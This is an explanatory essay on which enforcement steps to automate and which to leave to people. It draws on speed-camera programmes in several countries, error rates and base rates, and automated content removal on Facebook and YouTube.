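# Which enforcement decisions to automate and which to leave to people

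## What does it mean to automate an enforcement decision?

Automated enforcement is the use of machines to detect, judge or punish breaches of a rule, with little or no human attention to each case. Speed cameras are the most familiar example. Online platforms use software to take down posts and close accounts, exchanges use it to stop trading when prices move too fast, and banks use it to block payments to people and companies on government sanctions lists. An enforcement decision is any step in going from a suspected violation to a consequence: detecting the violation, identifying who is behind it, judging it, penalising it, or reviewing the outcome. Most cases involve several of these steps, and a machine can take some while people take the rest.

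### The path of a speeding ticket

Speed cameras in the Australian state of Victoria automate the measurement of speed, but people judge each case three times before a driver is fined. The Victorian Government's *Speed verification* describes how a fixed camera photographs a speeding car and records the date, time, place and speed. Two separate units measure the speed, and the case goes forward only if their readings match. Two officers then examine the record independently, and both must find an offence. Victoria Police make the final check and issue a fine only if they are also satisfied.

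According to NZTA's *How we confirm a safety camera offence*, New Zealand's transport agency confirms that the vehicle is identifiable and that the speed limit in the camera's record is correct, then uses the plate number to find the person registered as responsible for the vehicle. After a second review, a computer calculates the fee from the excess speed, so nobody decides how much an individual driver should pay. Minneapolis uses a similar tariff. According to the City of Minneapolis' *Traffic safety camera warnings and citations*, the first violation brings a warning, and after that the fine is $40 from 10 miles per hour over the limit and $80 from 20. People still judged how severe each level of speeding was, but they did so when they set the amounts for all drivers.

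*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides law enforcement into three stages. Surveillance covers everything up to the finding that an offence may have occurred. Analysis covers identifying the suspect, deciding on guilt and fixing the sentence. Action is carrying out the sentence. With a red-light camera, the sensor that trips when a car crosses on red is surveillance, looking up the number plate is analysis, and printing and mailing the ticket is action. All three stages can run without a person, but the paper argues that whoever automates one should deliberately keep some human inefficiency in another. It also points out that one stage can create pressure to automate another, since cheap surveillance produces more suspected violations than human staff can analyse.

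The scheme is useful, but its analysis step is broad. It includes finding the owner of a car, deciding whether the driver broke the law and choosing the penalty, and a machine may be very good at one of these and poor at another. The scheme also needs a first step for setting the rule that the machine applies and a last step for review after the penalty.

An experiment by the same research group suggests that programmers who automate a law have to settle parts of the rule that legislators left open. The researchers recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would count the violations and issue mock tickets. The programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog. Hartzog and colleagues report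 that the highest counts exceeded 500 tickets for a single trip, on a route where drivers met at most two police cars. The programmers, none of whom had legal training, had to choose whether a continuous stretch of speeding was one offence or hundreds. They also had to choose whether to allow a margin, since on hills the car drifted over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) describes the same problem in a real regulation on tachographs, the devices that record how long professional drivers spend at the wheel. Computers enforce it automatically, and where its text is unclear, programmers rather than legislators end up deciding what is lawful.

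A fault on English roads shows the damage an error at this step can do. Some motorways and major roads have variable limits shown on electronic signs. Some of the cameras lagged behind the signs, by about ten seconds according to Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding*, so a driver could pass a sign showing 60 miles per hour while the camera still enforced 40. Simon Lightwood, the minister responsible, told Parliament in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network* (2025) that this had happened about 2,650 times since 2021. The cameras applied the wrong limit, but nothing in this account suggests that they misread anyone's speed. Victoria's second measurement would not have caught the error, because it compares one speed reading with another. New Zealand's check does cover the recorded limit, although a ten-second lag would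 be hard to spot without a log from the sign itself.

Police review was supposed to be a safeguard. National Highways, the state-owned company that runs these roads, only supplies the data, and the police examine the evidence and decide whether to prosecute, as the UK government's *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly* explains. Yet the fault lasted about four years, and the company reported it to ministers only after somebody challenged a speeding offence on the M5 motorway.

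### Where a person can stand

People can take part in enforcement at three points. Under prior approval, a person must agree before each action or penalty takes effect. Under flag review, a person examines only the cases that a machine has marked, and the rest pass without human review. In an appeal, a person examines a decision after it has taken effect, at the request of someone it affects.

Prior approval and flag review often occur together. In Victoria, officers see only the cars that a camera has flagged, and they must approve each fine before it goes out. A system can also have one without the other, as when a machine acts at once and a person reviews the case later, or when an official has to approve every action, suspicious or not.

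Each arrangement corrects different mistakes. In flag review, the reviewer can clear an innocent person but never sees the violations that the machine missed. The share of flagged cases that reviewers reject varies. The officer who checked red-light camera cases in Modesto, California, told a journalist quoted by Hartzog and colleagues that he rejected about 20% of them. Checking around 40 cars a day took him a few hours, which helps explain why agencies with millions of cases look for ways to avoid reviewing each one.

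Appeals cost the agency much less, because most people never make one. But somebody fined $40 in error may simply pay, so having few appeals is poor evidence of having few mistakes. It also matters who reviews the appeal. In Montgomery County, Maryland, a designated official must review a camera citation if the recipient asks in time, and must void it if it is wrong, according to the Montgomery County Police. California goes further for its automated speed cameras by requiring an examiner who is independent of the office that issues the notices, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

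### Stopping, punishing and preventing

A hold is a temporary stop on an action, payment, post or trade while someone checks the matter or a set time runs out. A sanction is a lasting consequence such as a fine, a ban or a loss of access. (In the plural, and about states or listed persons, "sanctions" keeps its usual diplomatic meaning.)

The English authorities had to deal with both. On 17 October 2025 National Highways imposed a hold with one instruction, telling its camera supplier to pause the transfer of variable-speed data to the police. Undoing the sanctions took far more work, because police forces had to trace the drivers, refund fines, take points off licences and correct prosecutions. According to Lightwood, police chiefs also had pending cases cancelled whether or not the fault had affected them, which meant dropping tens of thousands of speed awareness courses and thousands of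 older penalties and prosecutions.

All else being equal, it is safer to let a machine impose holds than sanctions, as long as the holds are short. A payment that arrives a day late is usually a nuisance, but a tenant whose payment is delayed for a month can lose their home. If nobody is obliged to lift a hold, it is effectively a sanction.

Automated enforcement can also either punish an act or prevent it. A speed camera leads to a fine after the driver speeds, while a limiter in the engine makes speeding impossible. Hartzog and colleagues discuss a preventive proposal from the legal scholar Michael Rich, for cars that measure the driver's blood alcohol and make drunk driving impossible. Prevention has an advantage when the harm is grave, because a fine cannot undo a death. But it also leaves no opportunity for anyone to hear an excuse. Many legal systems accept that a person may break a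 law to avoid a worse harm. A driver who sped to get a patient to hospital can make that argument to a court afterwards, but a limiter would have stopped the driver from speeding whatever the reason. A hold is a compromise between punishment and prevention, because it prevents the act only for a limited time.

### Why an accurate filter can be wrong nearly every time

People often confuse four quantities used to describe how well a machine detects violations. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the machine flags or stops. The false-negative rate is the share of real violations that it misses. The base rate is the share of all checked cases that are real violations. Precision is the share of flagged or stopped cases that are real violations.

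Suppose a bank checks 1,000,000 payments, of which 10 are illegal. Its filter catches 99% of the illegal payments and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On average the outcome looks like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal payments | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Legal payments | 10,000 | 989,990 | 999,990 |
| All payments | 10,010 | 989,990 | 1,000,000 |

The filter raises about 10,000 flags, and only about 1 in 1,000 of them is right. At five minutes a flag, the bank's staff would spend more than 800 hours to find ten payments. If b is the base rate, m the false-negative rate and f the false-positive rate, then

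precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f].

When violations are rare, b is tiny, so the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Catching the last 1% of illegal payments would barely change precision, but cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would raise it to about 1 in 100. The base rate matters just as much. If 1 payment in 100 were illegal, half of the original filter's flags would be correct. So people can't judge how far to trust a flag from a "99% accurate" filter unless they also know how common the violation is.

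Real systems work this way too. Queensland, another Australian state, uses image-recognition software to spot drivers who hold a phone or wear no seatbelt. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the totals for 2024. The software made 208.4 million assessments and flagged 2.7 million for human reviewers at the company that runs it. They sent 137,000 on to the state revenue office, where two people checked each one, and the office issued 114,000 fines. About 4% of the software's flags ended in a fine, compared with about 83% of the cases that reached the revenue office. If every fine was deserved and every other flag was a mistake, the software's false-positive rate was around 1.2%, close to that of the imaginary bank. This estimate is rough, since the 114,000 fines include some that the office later withdrew. The false-negative rate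 can't be calculated from these totals, because they don't include the number of offences among the 205.7 million assessments that the software dismissed.

Public statements about error need care for the same reason. Lightwood told Parliament that the English fault affected fewer than 0.1% of camera activations. That figure is a share of the flags, so it relates to precision. A false-positive rate divides the mistakes by the number of drivers who kept to the limit, and the two figures can differ greatly.

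### Rules and standards

All of these rates depend on there being a fact about whether a violation occurred, which is simple enough for some laws. Lawyers distinguish rules, which state in advance exactly what counts as compliance, from standards, which leave that to judgement in the circumstances. A 50 km/h speed limit is a rule, while a ban on dangerous driving is a standard. Rules are easier to automate because the lawmaker has already made the judgement and set a number to compare with a sensor reading. To apply a standard such as dangerous driving, someone has to weigh the rain, the traffic, the state of the brakes and perhaps the driver's reasons, most of which a camera does not record.

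Until the end of 1998, Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and instead required drivers to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed. A driver who had been going 85 miles per hour argued before the Montana Supreme Court (1998) that the law gave him no fair notice of the speed it allowed. The court struck the limit down by four votes to three, and the state's attorney general then asked for numerical limits, as Truck News' *Montana looks for a quick solution on speed limits* reported. The statute in the Montana Legislature's *61-8-303. Speed restrictions, MCA* combines fixed limits, such as 70 miles per hour by day on many highways, with a duty to drive no faster than is reasonable and prudent in the conditions. A driver doing 60 on sheet ice may well breach that duty, but a speed camera enforcing a 70 limit would not detect it.

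Language models have weakened the case for leaving all standards to people. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on a car-accident case that other researchers had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. The question was which state's law applied, and either a rule or a standard decided it, depending on the version of the case. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time under both the rule and the standard, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. However, the experimenters had built the standard to have one right answer and supplied the facts in writing. Posner and Saran also note that a judge who departs from that answer may be using the latitude that a standard is meant to give.

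Results are more mixed for questions without a right answer. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and about 250 people for reasonable quantities in 25 legal settings, such as how many minutes a typical police traffic stop should take. The models' answers broadly tracked the human ones but varied less, and the models occasionally treated a standard as a fixed rule. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found models good at identifying the factors that matter to people's judgements of reasonableness, but poor at judging how much weight to give them. In enforcement, getting the facts may be harder than judging what is reasonable. Even a model that reasons well about dangerous driving has only a photograph and a speed to work with unless someone gathers more evidence.

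The question is which steps in the chain a machine should take alone and which need a person to approve them beforehand, review flags or hear appeals. People have tried answers on a large scale in traffic policing, online platforms, financial markets and sanctions compliance. The same question now applies to AI monitors, which are AI systems that check what other AI systems do and can flag, block or report it. It is unclear how many of the earlier answers hold for them.

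## Do speed cameras make roads safer, and why do some lose public support?

Speed cameras reduce crashes on nearby roads, probably by about 15%, though a large study of New York City suggests the effect may be bigger. Even so, England's motorway operator is giving up 154 cameras because of faults dating from a 2019 upgrade. Suffolk County, New York, ended its camera programme even though supporters thought the safety results were good.

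### From a passing car to a fine

The speed camera system in Ricany, a town just outside Prague, is unusually well documented because the town gave two economists its records of every car that passed. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) describes how the system works. Cameras at both ends of a measurement zone several hundred metres long read each car's number plate and record the time. The system then calculates the average speed of every car, speeding or not, from how long it took to get through the zone.

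Drivers then get two concessions. To prevent appeals, the town rounds the speed down to a whole number and subtracts 3 km/h before working out which fine applies. The police also send a ticket only if the measured speed was at least 14 km/h above the limit, so a driver could do 63 on a 50 km/h road without getting one. No law sets this threshold, and the authorities never announced it. Drivers exceeded the limit on roughly 14% of rides but went fast enough for a ticket on only about 0.3%, so around 98% of speeding rides fell below the threshold. The police gave every driver the same leniency by choosing one number, whereas the programmers who coded a speed limit for Hartzog and colleagues each had to choose their own.

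An officer verifies each remaining case, with no discretion to let a driver off, and passes it to the town's civilian staff. They send the ticket to the car's owner, so the town doesn't have to prove who was driving. In return, the penalty is only a fine, with no penalty points. The fine is about $39 for driving up to 20 km/h over the limit and $82 for 20 to 40 km/h over. Faster drivers face a different procedure that does lead to points. This trade seems sensible because a simple procedure is easier to justify when the penalty is light.

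About 80% of owners pay straight away. The others go through something like a trial, and those who lose pay 1,500 to 2,500 Czech crowns for a minor offence instead of 900. An innocent owner who doubts that the town will believe them therefore has a good reason to pay the 900 crowns, so the high payment rate is weak evidence that the tickets are accurate.

### Fewer crashes near the cameras

New York City started with 20 speed cameras in 2013 and had 2,200 by 2023, covering all 750 school zones, according to NYU Tandon's *NYC speed cameras take six months to change driver behavior*. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (Stagoff-Belfort, Ben-Menachem and Beck, 2025) estimates the cameras' effects by combining data on 700,000 collisions, 200,000 injuries and 18 million tickets with the dates on which the city introduced about 2,000 cameras between 2014 and 2023.

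The city introduced the cameras gradually, so some places had one while others did not yet. A difference-in-differences design compares how much collisions changed in the two groups over the same months. If collisions fell from 100 to 80 near new cameras and from 100 to 95 at the places still without one, the estimated effect would be 15 fewer collisions, because collisions near the cameras would probably have fallen by 5 anyway. The method removes the influence of anything that affects the whole city equally, such as a mild winter or a rise in fuel prices.

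Stagoff-Belfort and colleagues found that cameras reduced collisions by an average of 5% per month and injuries by 2.5%. Over the first seven months, collisions declined by 30% and injuries by 16%. These figures are consistent if the monthly declines compound, since 0.95⁷ is about 0.70 and 0.975⁷ is about 0.84. In that case, collisions had fallen 30% by the seventh month, and the average reduction over the seven months would be about 18%.

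Rutgers University's *STUDY* (2025), a press release from one of the universities involved, reports that the effect applies within 900 feet (about 275 metres) of intersections. The effect was largest in Manhattan and Brooklyn, and in places with more traffic and more intensive camera enforcement. The researchers note that they studied one city, where cameras operate only in school zones, and that police records miss some crashes. The missing crashes would bias the result only if drivers became more or less likely to report a crash after a camera was installed.

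A bigger worry with any study of this kind is how officials choose the sites. If they send cameras to places that have just had an unusually bad year, crashes there will tend to fall whether or not the cameras work. Drivers might also switch to other streets, and a count within 900 feet would miss any crashes they had there.

Simple comparisons over time are much weaker evidence, because many other things may have changed over the same period. New York City's reported crashes fell from 88,613 in the first 11 months of 2023 to 77,855 in the same months of 2025, and Streetsblog NYC's *Thursday's Headlines* suggests that cameras could explain the drop. But the city already had most of its cameras in 2023.

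The NYU researchers found a smaller effect when they studied the expansion from 2019 to 2021. Before the pandemic, crashes fell by 14% after the cameras were installed, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Deployment of Fixed Speed Cameras in New York City Reduced Traffic Crashes* (2025). The team modelled the time between crashes instead of counting crashes per year, which gives usable results sooner. At roughly 600 cameras installed in 2019, speeding tickets had dropped by 75% by the end of 2021. Most cameras took up to six months to have a strong effect. At a small group of sites, they made little difference in the first few months, and speeding rose sharply during the pandemic.

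*Do speed cameras reduce road traffic collisions?* (Graham, Naik and colleagues, 2019) reports almost the same estimate for England, an average reduction of 15% in collisions at camera sites. To account for site selection, the study combined a model of which places get cameras with a model of how many collisions to expect at each place. The estimate is sound if either model is right, but both could be wrong.

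Older studies consistently found fewer crashes near speed cameras, but the size of the reduction varied. *Speed cameras for the prevention of road traffic injuries and deaths* (2010), a review for the Cochrane database of medical evidence, covered 35 studies. Near cameras, crashes had fallen by 8% to 49%, and fatal and serious injury crashes by 11% to 44%. The studies differed so much in method and quality that the reviewers declined to calculate an average. A literature review in *Voronoi-Based Heuristic Algorithms for Speed Camera Location Considering Area-Wide Influence* reports benefits in countries as different as Norway, Rwanda and Qatar, at distances of a few hundred metres to several kilometres from the cameras.

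A reduction of about 15% seems a reasonable working estimate for crashes near a camera, because two teams reached it in different countries using different methods. The larger New York estimate also deserves some weight because it covers a longer period and more cameras. All of these estimates are for crashes near cameras, and the reduction across a whole city would be smaller if most roads had no camera nearby.

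### What one ticket changes

Most studies of punishment observe offenders only when the police catch them again. The Ricany cameras also recorded legal rides, so Dušek and Traxler could track how people drove after getting a ticket. Their data cover 26 million rides by more than 1.3 million cars, and about 48,000 of those cars received at least one ticket.

The hidden threshold served as a natural experiment. A driver whose fastest ride in four months was 13.9 km/h over the limit is probably much like one who reached 14.1, but only the second gets a ticket. If the two groups drive differently over the following months, the ticket is the likely cause. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, is more convincing here because drivers did not know the threshold and could not aim to stay just under it.

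A ticket cut the share of rides above the limit from 30% to 20% and the chance of another ticket by 70%. Drivers responded immediately, and the effect had not faded two years later. They also slowed down in the town's other camera zones and showed no sign of speeding elsewhere to compensate. A separate analysis that compared each car with itself before and after its ticket arrived gave almost identical results. The main limitation is that the data track cars, which several people may share.

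More than doubling the fine made little difference. Drivers just above the threshold for the $82 fine behaved much like those just below it, except in conditions that favoured speeding, where the higher fine had some extra effect. Fines in Ricany do not rise for repeat offenders, insurers do not learn about the tickets, and no owner loses a licence over one. Learning that the limit was enforced seems to have been enough for most drivers. Stagoff-Belfort and colleagues drew a similar lesson from New York, where violations fell by 26.5% between a camera's first and second month. Streetsblog NYC quotes them as writing that "effective deterrence does not require harsh penalties".

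If a small fine deters speeding nearly as well as a large one, a city can keep its fines low without giving up much safety, and drivers fined by mistake lose less money.

Ticketed drivers mostly slowed to just below the legal limit rather than to 13 km/h above it, so they had not worked out how much speeding the police tolerated. Dušek and Traxler argue that keeping this threshold secret made the tickets more effective. But a driver who doesn't know the threshold can't check whether the police applied it correctly. The secret is also hard to keep, as the paper itself made the number public.

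### The English motorway cameras

England's variable-limit cameras are the clearest recent case of a safety programme undone by its errors. The lag between signs and cameras caused only about 1 in 2,300 of the affected cameras' activations since 2021. That error rate is low compared with many automated systems, but at the scale of New York's programme it would mean about 8,000 wrong tickets out of 18 million.

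The response did more damage than one would expect from the rate alone. According to Auto Express, Avon and Somerset Police flagged a case in January 2025, and National Highways at first believed the problem was confined to one site on the M5. The company did not pause the data until October, and the public heard nothing until December. Lightwood told Parliament that ministers had not wanted to undermine confidence in enforcement, or affect how people drove, before a solution was ready.

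If ministers had announced that the cameras were out of action, some drivers would probably have sped up, but the delay meant that people who had been wrongly punished waited two more months to find out. Some of them had lost far more than the fine, and it is much harder to compensate someone who could not get to work for six months than to refund a fine. In a House of Lords exchange recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), the transport minister Lord Hendy said that those affected could submit evidence of their costs, including costs from losing a licence.

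The Department for Transport appointed Tracey Westall to lead an independent review, which was published in November 2026. Ames (2026), in the scathing blog post *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence*, quotes the review at length. The fault affected 154 cameras in 22 police force areas, and National Highways and others missed ten opportunities to bring it under control. Westall criticised the limited use of data, wrong assumptions about the cause and scale of the problem, and a failure to listen to people who raised concerns. Most of these are management failures. The company had treated an early warning about a whole type of camera as a complaint about one location.

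Lightwood told Parliament in December 2025 that the Home Office had approved a solution, but repairing the system proved harder than he had expected. Ames (2026) reported in *Speed camera go-slow continues* that the solution was still not in place ten months later. The fault affected cameras along 440 miles of road. Testing then uncovered a potential second fault from the same upgrade. The Home Office revoked the cameras' type approval, the official certification that National Highways' contract depended on. Jervis (2026) notes in *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined* that this in effect made the cameras unusable for catching speeding drivers. National Highways is ending its arrangement with the supplier, Verra Mobility, to use the cameras for enforcement.

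The trouble began with an inaccuracy and lasted because nobody systematically compared the limits on the signs with the limits the cameras enforced. Contesting fines eventually exposed the error here, but it is a poor way to find such errors, because a driver has to remember which limit was showing at a particular second and be confident enough to dispute a certified device's reading. These accounts contain no evidence that anyone tolerated the fault to raise revenue.

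A London case may involve about 25 times as many fines as there were false activations on the motorways. BriefTea's *Court finds A20 40mph limit was invalid, putting 66,000 fines in doubt*, a short news digest, reports that a court found the 40 mph limit on the A20 between Sidcup and Swanley invalid, which puts 66,000 fines in doubt. Each fine was £100 and came with three penalty points, and some drivers faced losing their licences or jobs. Better cameras would not have helped if the limit itself had no legal force. Nor would having an extra officer check each photograph, because valid and invalid fines would have looked the same.

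### Cameras that look for phones

Detecting a phone in a driver's hand is harder than measuring speed, because software has to interpret a picture. Queensland's system, developed by the company Acusensus, has been in use since July 2021, as iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks* reports. The 2024 totals from the Queensland Audit Office also make it possible to work out how many cases each stage removed:

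| Stage | Cases entering | Cases removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-recognition software | 208.4 million | 205.7 million | 98.7% |
| Human review at the company | 2.7 million | 2.56 million | 95% |
| Two human reviewers at the state revenue office | 137,000 | 23,000 | 17% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | | |

These are assessments and not separate photographs, because the software may check one picture for both a phone and a seatbelt.

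The software makes nearly all the decisions to discard cases. This is a good use for it, because a wrongly discarded case lets an offender escape but doesn't harm an innocent driver. The company's staff still have about 7,400 cases a day to review. According to the auditors, sending this many to people lets them check more of the software's results while its accuracy improves. If the software gets better, the company could presumably use fewer reviewers.

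The last stage may matter most to drivers, although it looks minor in the table. Without it, the state could have sent out 23,000 more fines in a year, all in cases that the software and a human reviewer had already passed. Some of those drivers may have committed an offence that the picture did not show clearly enough, but the share removed is close to the 20% of red-light cases that the officer in Modesto said he rejected. It also helps that state officials make the final decision, rather than the contractor's employees. If a contractor earned more when more fines went out, its reviewers would have a reason to let doubtful cases through.

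Queensland's transport department also audits the software every week to see whether its results agree with human assessments. This helps because reviewing flagged pictures can't reveal the offences that the software dismisses. The system also crops the pictures automatically so that the company's reviewers see less of people's private lives. Anyone fined can contest the fine in court.

The auditors criticised the department for not completing a full ethical risk assessment, a requirement the state introduced in September 2024, three years after the cameras. Without one, the department can't be sure that it has found all the risks or that its safeguards are adequate. The coverage was more alarming than the audit. Smy, writing for the motoring site CarExpert, reported concerns that the state may have issued fines unfairly and in breach of privacy laws. The audit lists inaccurate image recognition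 and unfair decisions among the risks to manage, but it did not find that many drivers had been wrongly fined. The department could have responded better to these concerns if it had completed the assessment and published its error rates.

### Money, fairness and politics

A programme can also end without a scandal over errors. Streetsblog NYC, which strongly favours cameras, says that Suffolk County ended its programme even though its results were similar to New York City's. The two programmes are not quite comparable, because Suffolk's cameras enforced red lights, not speed limits.

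The evidence on red-light cameras is more mixed than the evidence on speed cameras. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes*, an overview of systematic reviews, describes one review that found they reduced casualty crashes overall. Another found that right-angle collisions fell by about 10% while rear-end collisions rose by 40%, perhaps because drivers brake suddenly to avoid a ticket. Right-angle crashes are often worse, so the net effect could still be good, but residents who have seen more rear-end collisions at a junction have some reason to be sceptical.

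New York City instead expanded its use of speed cameras. A 2019 state law allowed them in 750 school zones, and in 2022 the state let them run around the clock in response to more speeding and deaths at night, according to the City of New York. Regular published evaluations presumably made this expansion easier, although Suffolk's programme ended despite them.

The suspicion that speed cameras are there to make money is hard to dispel, because fines raise revenue whatever their purpose. Smy reports that Queensland's revenue from traffic fines tripled to A$464.3 million in one financial year. That increase could reflect more cameras, higher fines or more offences, so we can't tell from it whether the cameras are there to make money. Trends at individual sites are more informative. In New York, violations had fallen by 47.7% by a camera's fifth month, so a camera that works brings in less money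 over time. A city that relies on steady income from its cameras will be short of money when people drive more safely, and may be tempted to put cameras where they earn the most instead of where the most crashes happen. Paying a contractor for each ticket creates the same temptation.

Fairness is an argument both for and against speed cameras. Rutgers University points out that traffic stops are the most common form of contact between Americans and the police, and that officers have used minor violations as a pretext for racially biased stops that sometimes end in a death. A camera removes the roadside encounter and treats every passing car alike. But officials still decide which neighbourhoods get the cameras, and people who live near one will drive past it far more often than others.

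A flat fine also takes a larger share of income from the poor. Ricany's lower fine is 3.5% of the average monthly wage, so someone earning half the average pays 7% of a month's wage. Since the higher fine there added so little deterrence, a city worried about this could probably cut its fines without making its roads much more dangerous.

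## What happens when platforms let software remove posts and accounts?

Software now makes most of the removal decisions on Facebook. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, estimates that about one in ten removals on the two platforms is a mistake. Most of these mistakes remove a single post. Losing a whole account does much more damage, and many people who have lost one say they could not get a person to look at their case.

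### From a post to a ban

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of detection software. Rate limits restrict how quickly an account can post or do other things, which stops many bots. Matching software looks for copies of material the company has already judged to break its rules. Artificial intelligence assesses posts that nobody has judged before.

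Matching usually relies on a hash, a short code computed from a file that works like a fingerprint. The platform keeps a bank of hashes of forbidden images, computes the hash of each new upload and removes the upload if its hash is identical or nearly identical to one in the bank. Companies share some of these banks. The digital-rights group CDT (2022) notes that Meta takes part in a shared database of terrorist material and probably has its own bank as well. Matching is fast and cheap to run, but it ignores context, so a picture gets the same hash in a news report as in an extremist's post.

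A classifier is a program trained on posts that people have labelled. It scores each new post for how likely it is to break a particular rule, and the platform decides what happens at each score. The platform might remove everything above 0.95, send posts between 0.7 and 0.95 to a reviewer and leave the rest alone. Lowering the threshold for removal catches more violations but removes more posts that break no rule. Facebook's software can also demote a post so that fewer people see it, and it picks cases for human review by how severe they are, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to be violations.

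Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can check a post against the written text of a rule. This makes rules easier to change than with a classifier, which generally needs new labelled examples when a rule changes.

Meta has a sensible way of introducing new tools. Before launch, the software only records what it would have done, and people check those decisions against current posts. After launch, engineers track how many posts it removes, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed.

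Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of content in the European Union in the first half of 2025, not counting advertisements and Marketplace listings. Software removed 81% of them without a person deciding. It handled nearly all the spam, but people decided most cases of bullying and threats, where much depends on who is speaking to whom.

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions independently, explains in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) how removals can add up to a ban. A removal may bring a strike, which stays on the account for a year. The first strike usually leads only to a warning. After further strikes, the user loses features such as live broadcasting, and at a certain number Meta disables the account. Severe violations have a separate threshold, and a single post can be enough if the violation is as serious as child sexual exploitation.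 A wrongful removal can therefore leave an account closer to a ban for a year.

### One wrong entry in a matching bank

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest, with three officers beating a figure on the ground. Facebook removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in one of Meta's banks of prohibited images. The image should never have been in the bank, because a cartoon criticising the police broke no rule, as Meta accepted once the Oversight Board took up the case.

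By then the mistake had led to removals across the platform. Of the users affected, 215 appealed and 98% of them won. Each successful appeal restored one post, while the software went on removing other copies. Around 210 reversals for the same picture should have been more than enough to show Meta that the cartoon didn't belong in the bank, but Meta left it there.

A bank entry is more like a speed limit than a speeding ticket because it applies to everybody, as the invalid limit on London's A20 did. It would make sense to check an entry more carefully than an ordinary removal, perhaps by requiring two reviewers to agree, as Victoria does for each speeding fine. The extra work would be small compared with the number of posts that one entry can remove. But a platform can also correct a mistaken entry centrally. Meta eventually restored other copies of the cartoon too, including posts whose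 owners may never have appealed.

The Board recommended that Meta review an entry again when appeals succeed at a high rate, and that it limit how long a wrong entry stays in the bank after someone questions it. It also asked Meta to publish error rates for each policy, since Meta did not measure its banks' accuracy at that level. Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, described early tests of a tool that looks for patterns of successful appeals. By 2025 Meta was reporting that it reviews an entry again when the entry's removals or appeals look abnormal.

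### When YouTube sent its reviewers home

In spring 2020 the pandemic left YouTube with far fewer reviewers, so it removed videos with less human review. It accepted more removals of innocent videos rather than leave more violations online. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports 11.4 million removals between April and June, and software first detected 95% of those videos. YouTube had removed 6.1 million the previous quarter, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*.

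TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reports that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the quarter before. The rise in appeals is weak evidence of more mistakes by itself, because removals also nearly doubled and users appealed just under 3% of them in both quarters. But the share of appeals that succeeded rose from roughly a quarter to a half, which is fairly strong evidence that the additional removals were less accurate.

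Removals grew much faster in some categories than in others, and those for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Some of the extra removals may have been correct, since people were also uploading and watching different things during lockdown. The totals don't separate that effect from the effect of automation.

Software already found most violations before the pandemic. YouTube then lost much of the human review that clears innocent videos, as Queensland's reviewers do with pictures of drivers, so this does not simply compare machines with people. YouTube also chose to err towards removal. A setting more cautious about removal would have produced fewer wrongful removals and left more violations online.

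YouTube brought human moderators back in September 2020. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said that computers lacked people's ability to understand cultural context and nuance, according to YouGov. Language models have since become much better at this, so YouTube's experience is a poor guide to what today's software can do. But it still seems to be a mistake to remove a review step without making the software more cautious.

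### How one removal in ten can be wrong

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company removed less than 1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram worldwide, and less than 0.1% of all content in error. It puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram.

These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts and the platform removes 5,000, of which 500 broke no rule. It has removed 0.5% of all posts. Wrongful removals are 0.05% of all posts but 10% of removals, so precision is 90%. The low base rate explains the gap, as it did for the imaginary bank's payment filter.

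Meta counted more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook in the quarter and more than 16.2 million on Instagram, according to Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. Together, that is about 570,000 a day. At the stated precision, which is the share of removals that were correct, Meta must have removed roughly 490 million items. Meta says users published hundreds of billions of items. If that means at least 200 billion, Meta removed at most about 0.25% of them and wrongly removed at most about 0.03%. If mistakes were spread evenly, someone who posted or commented 1,000 times would have up to about a one in four chance of having something wrongly removed.

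Precision is the most useful of the three figures for deciding how far to trust a removal, but it averages over easy cases such as spam and hard ones such as satire. It also leaves out the violations that Meta missed, and a company can raise it by removing only the clearest cases.

Meta cut back its automation in 2025. In January it announced steps to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes, and by the summer it had reduced enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). In the third quarter, the prevalence of violating content stayed about the same in most areas. It rose in a few, including bullying on Facebook, which Meta attributed largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples. If these measurements are right, much of the earlier automation did more harm than good. But part of the improvement may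 reflect looser rules, because a post that no longer breaks a rule can't count as a missed violation.

An average error rate can also hide a short spike in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the error rate was steady in the last quarter of 2025, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. A software fault affects every case it touches until someone notices, whereas a tired reviewer makes mistakes one at a time.

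### Meta's shift to language models

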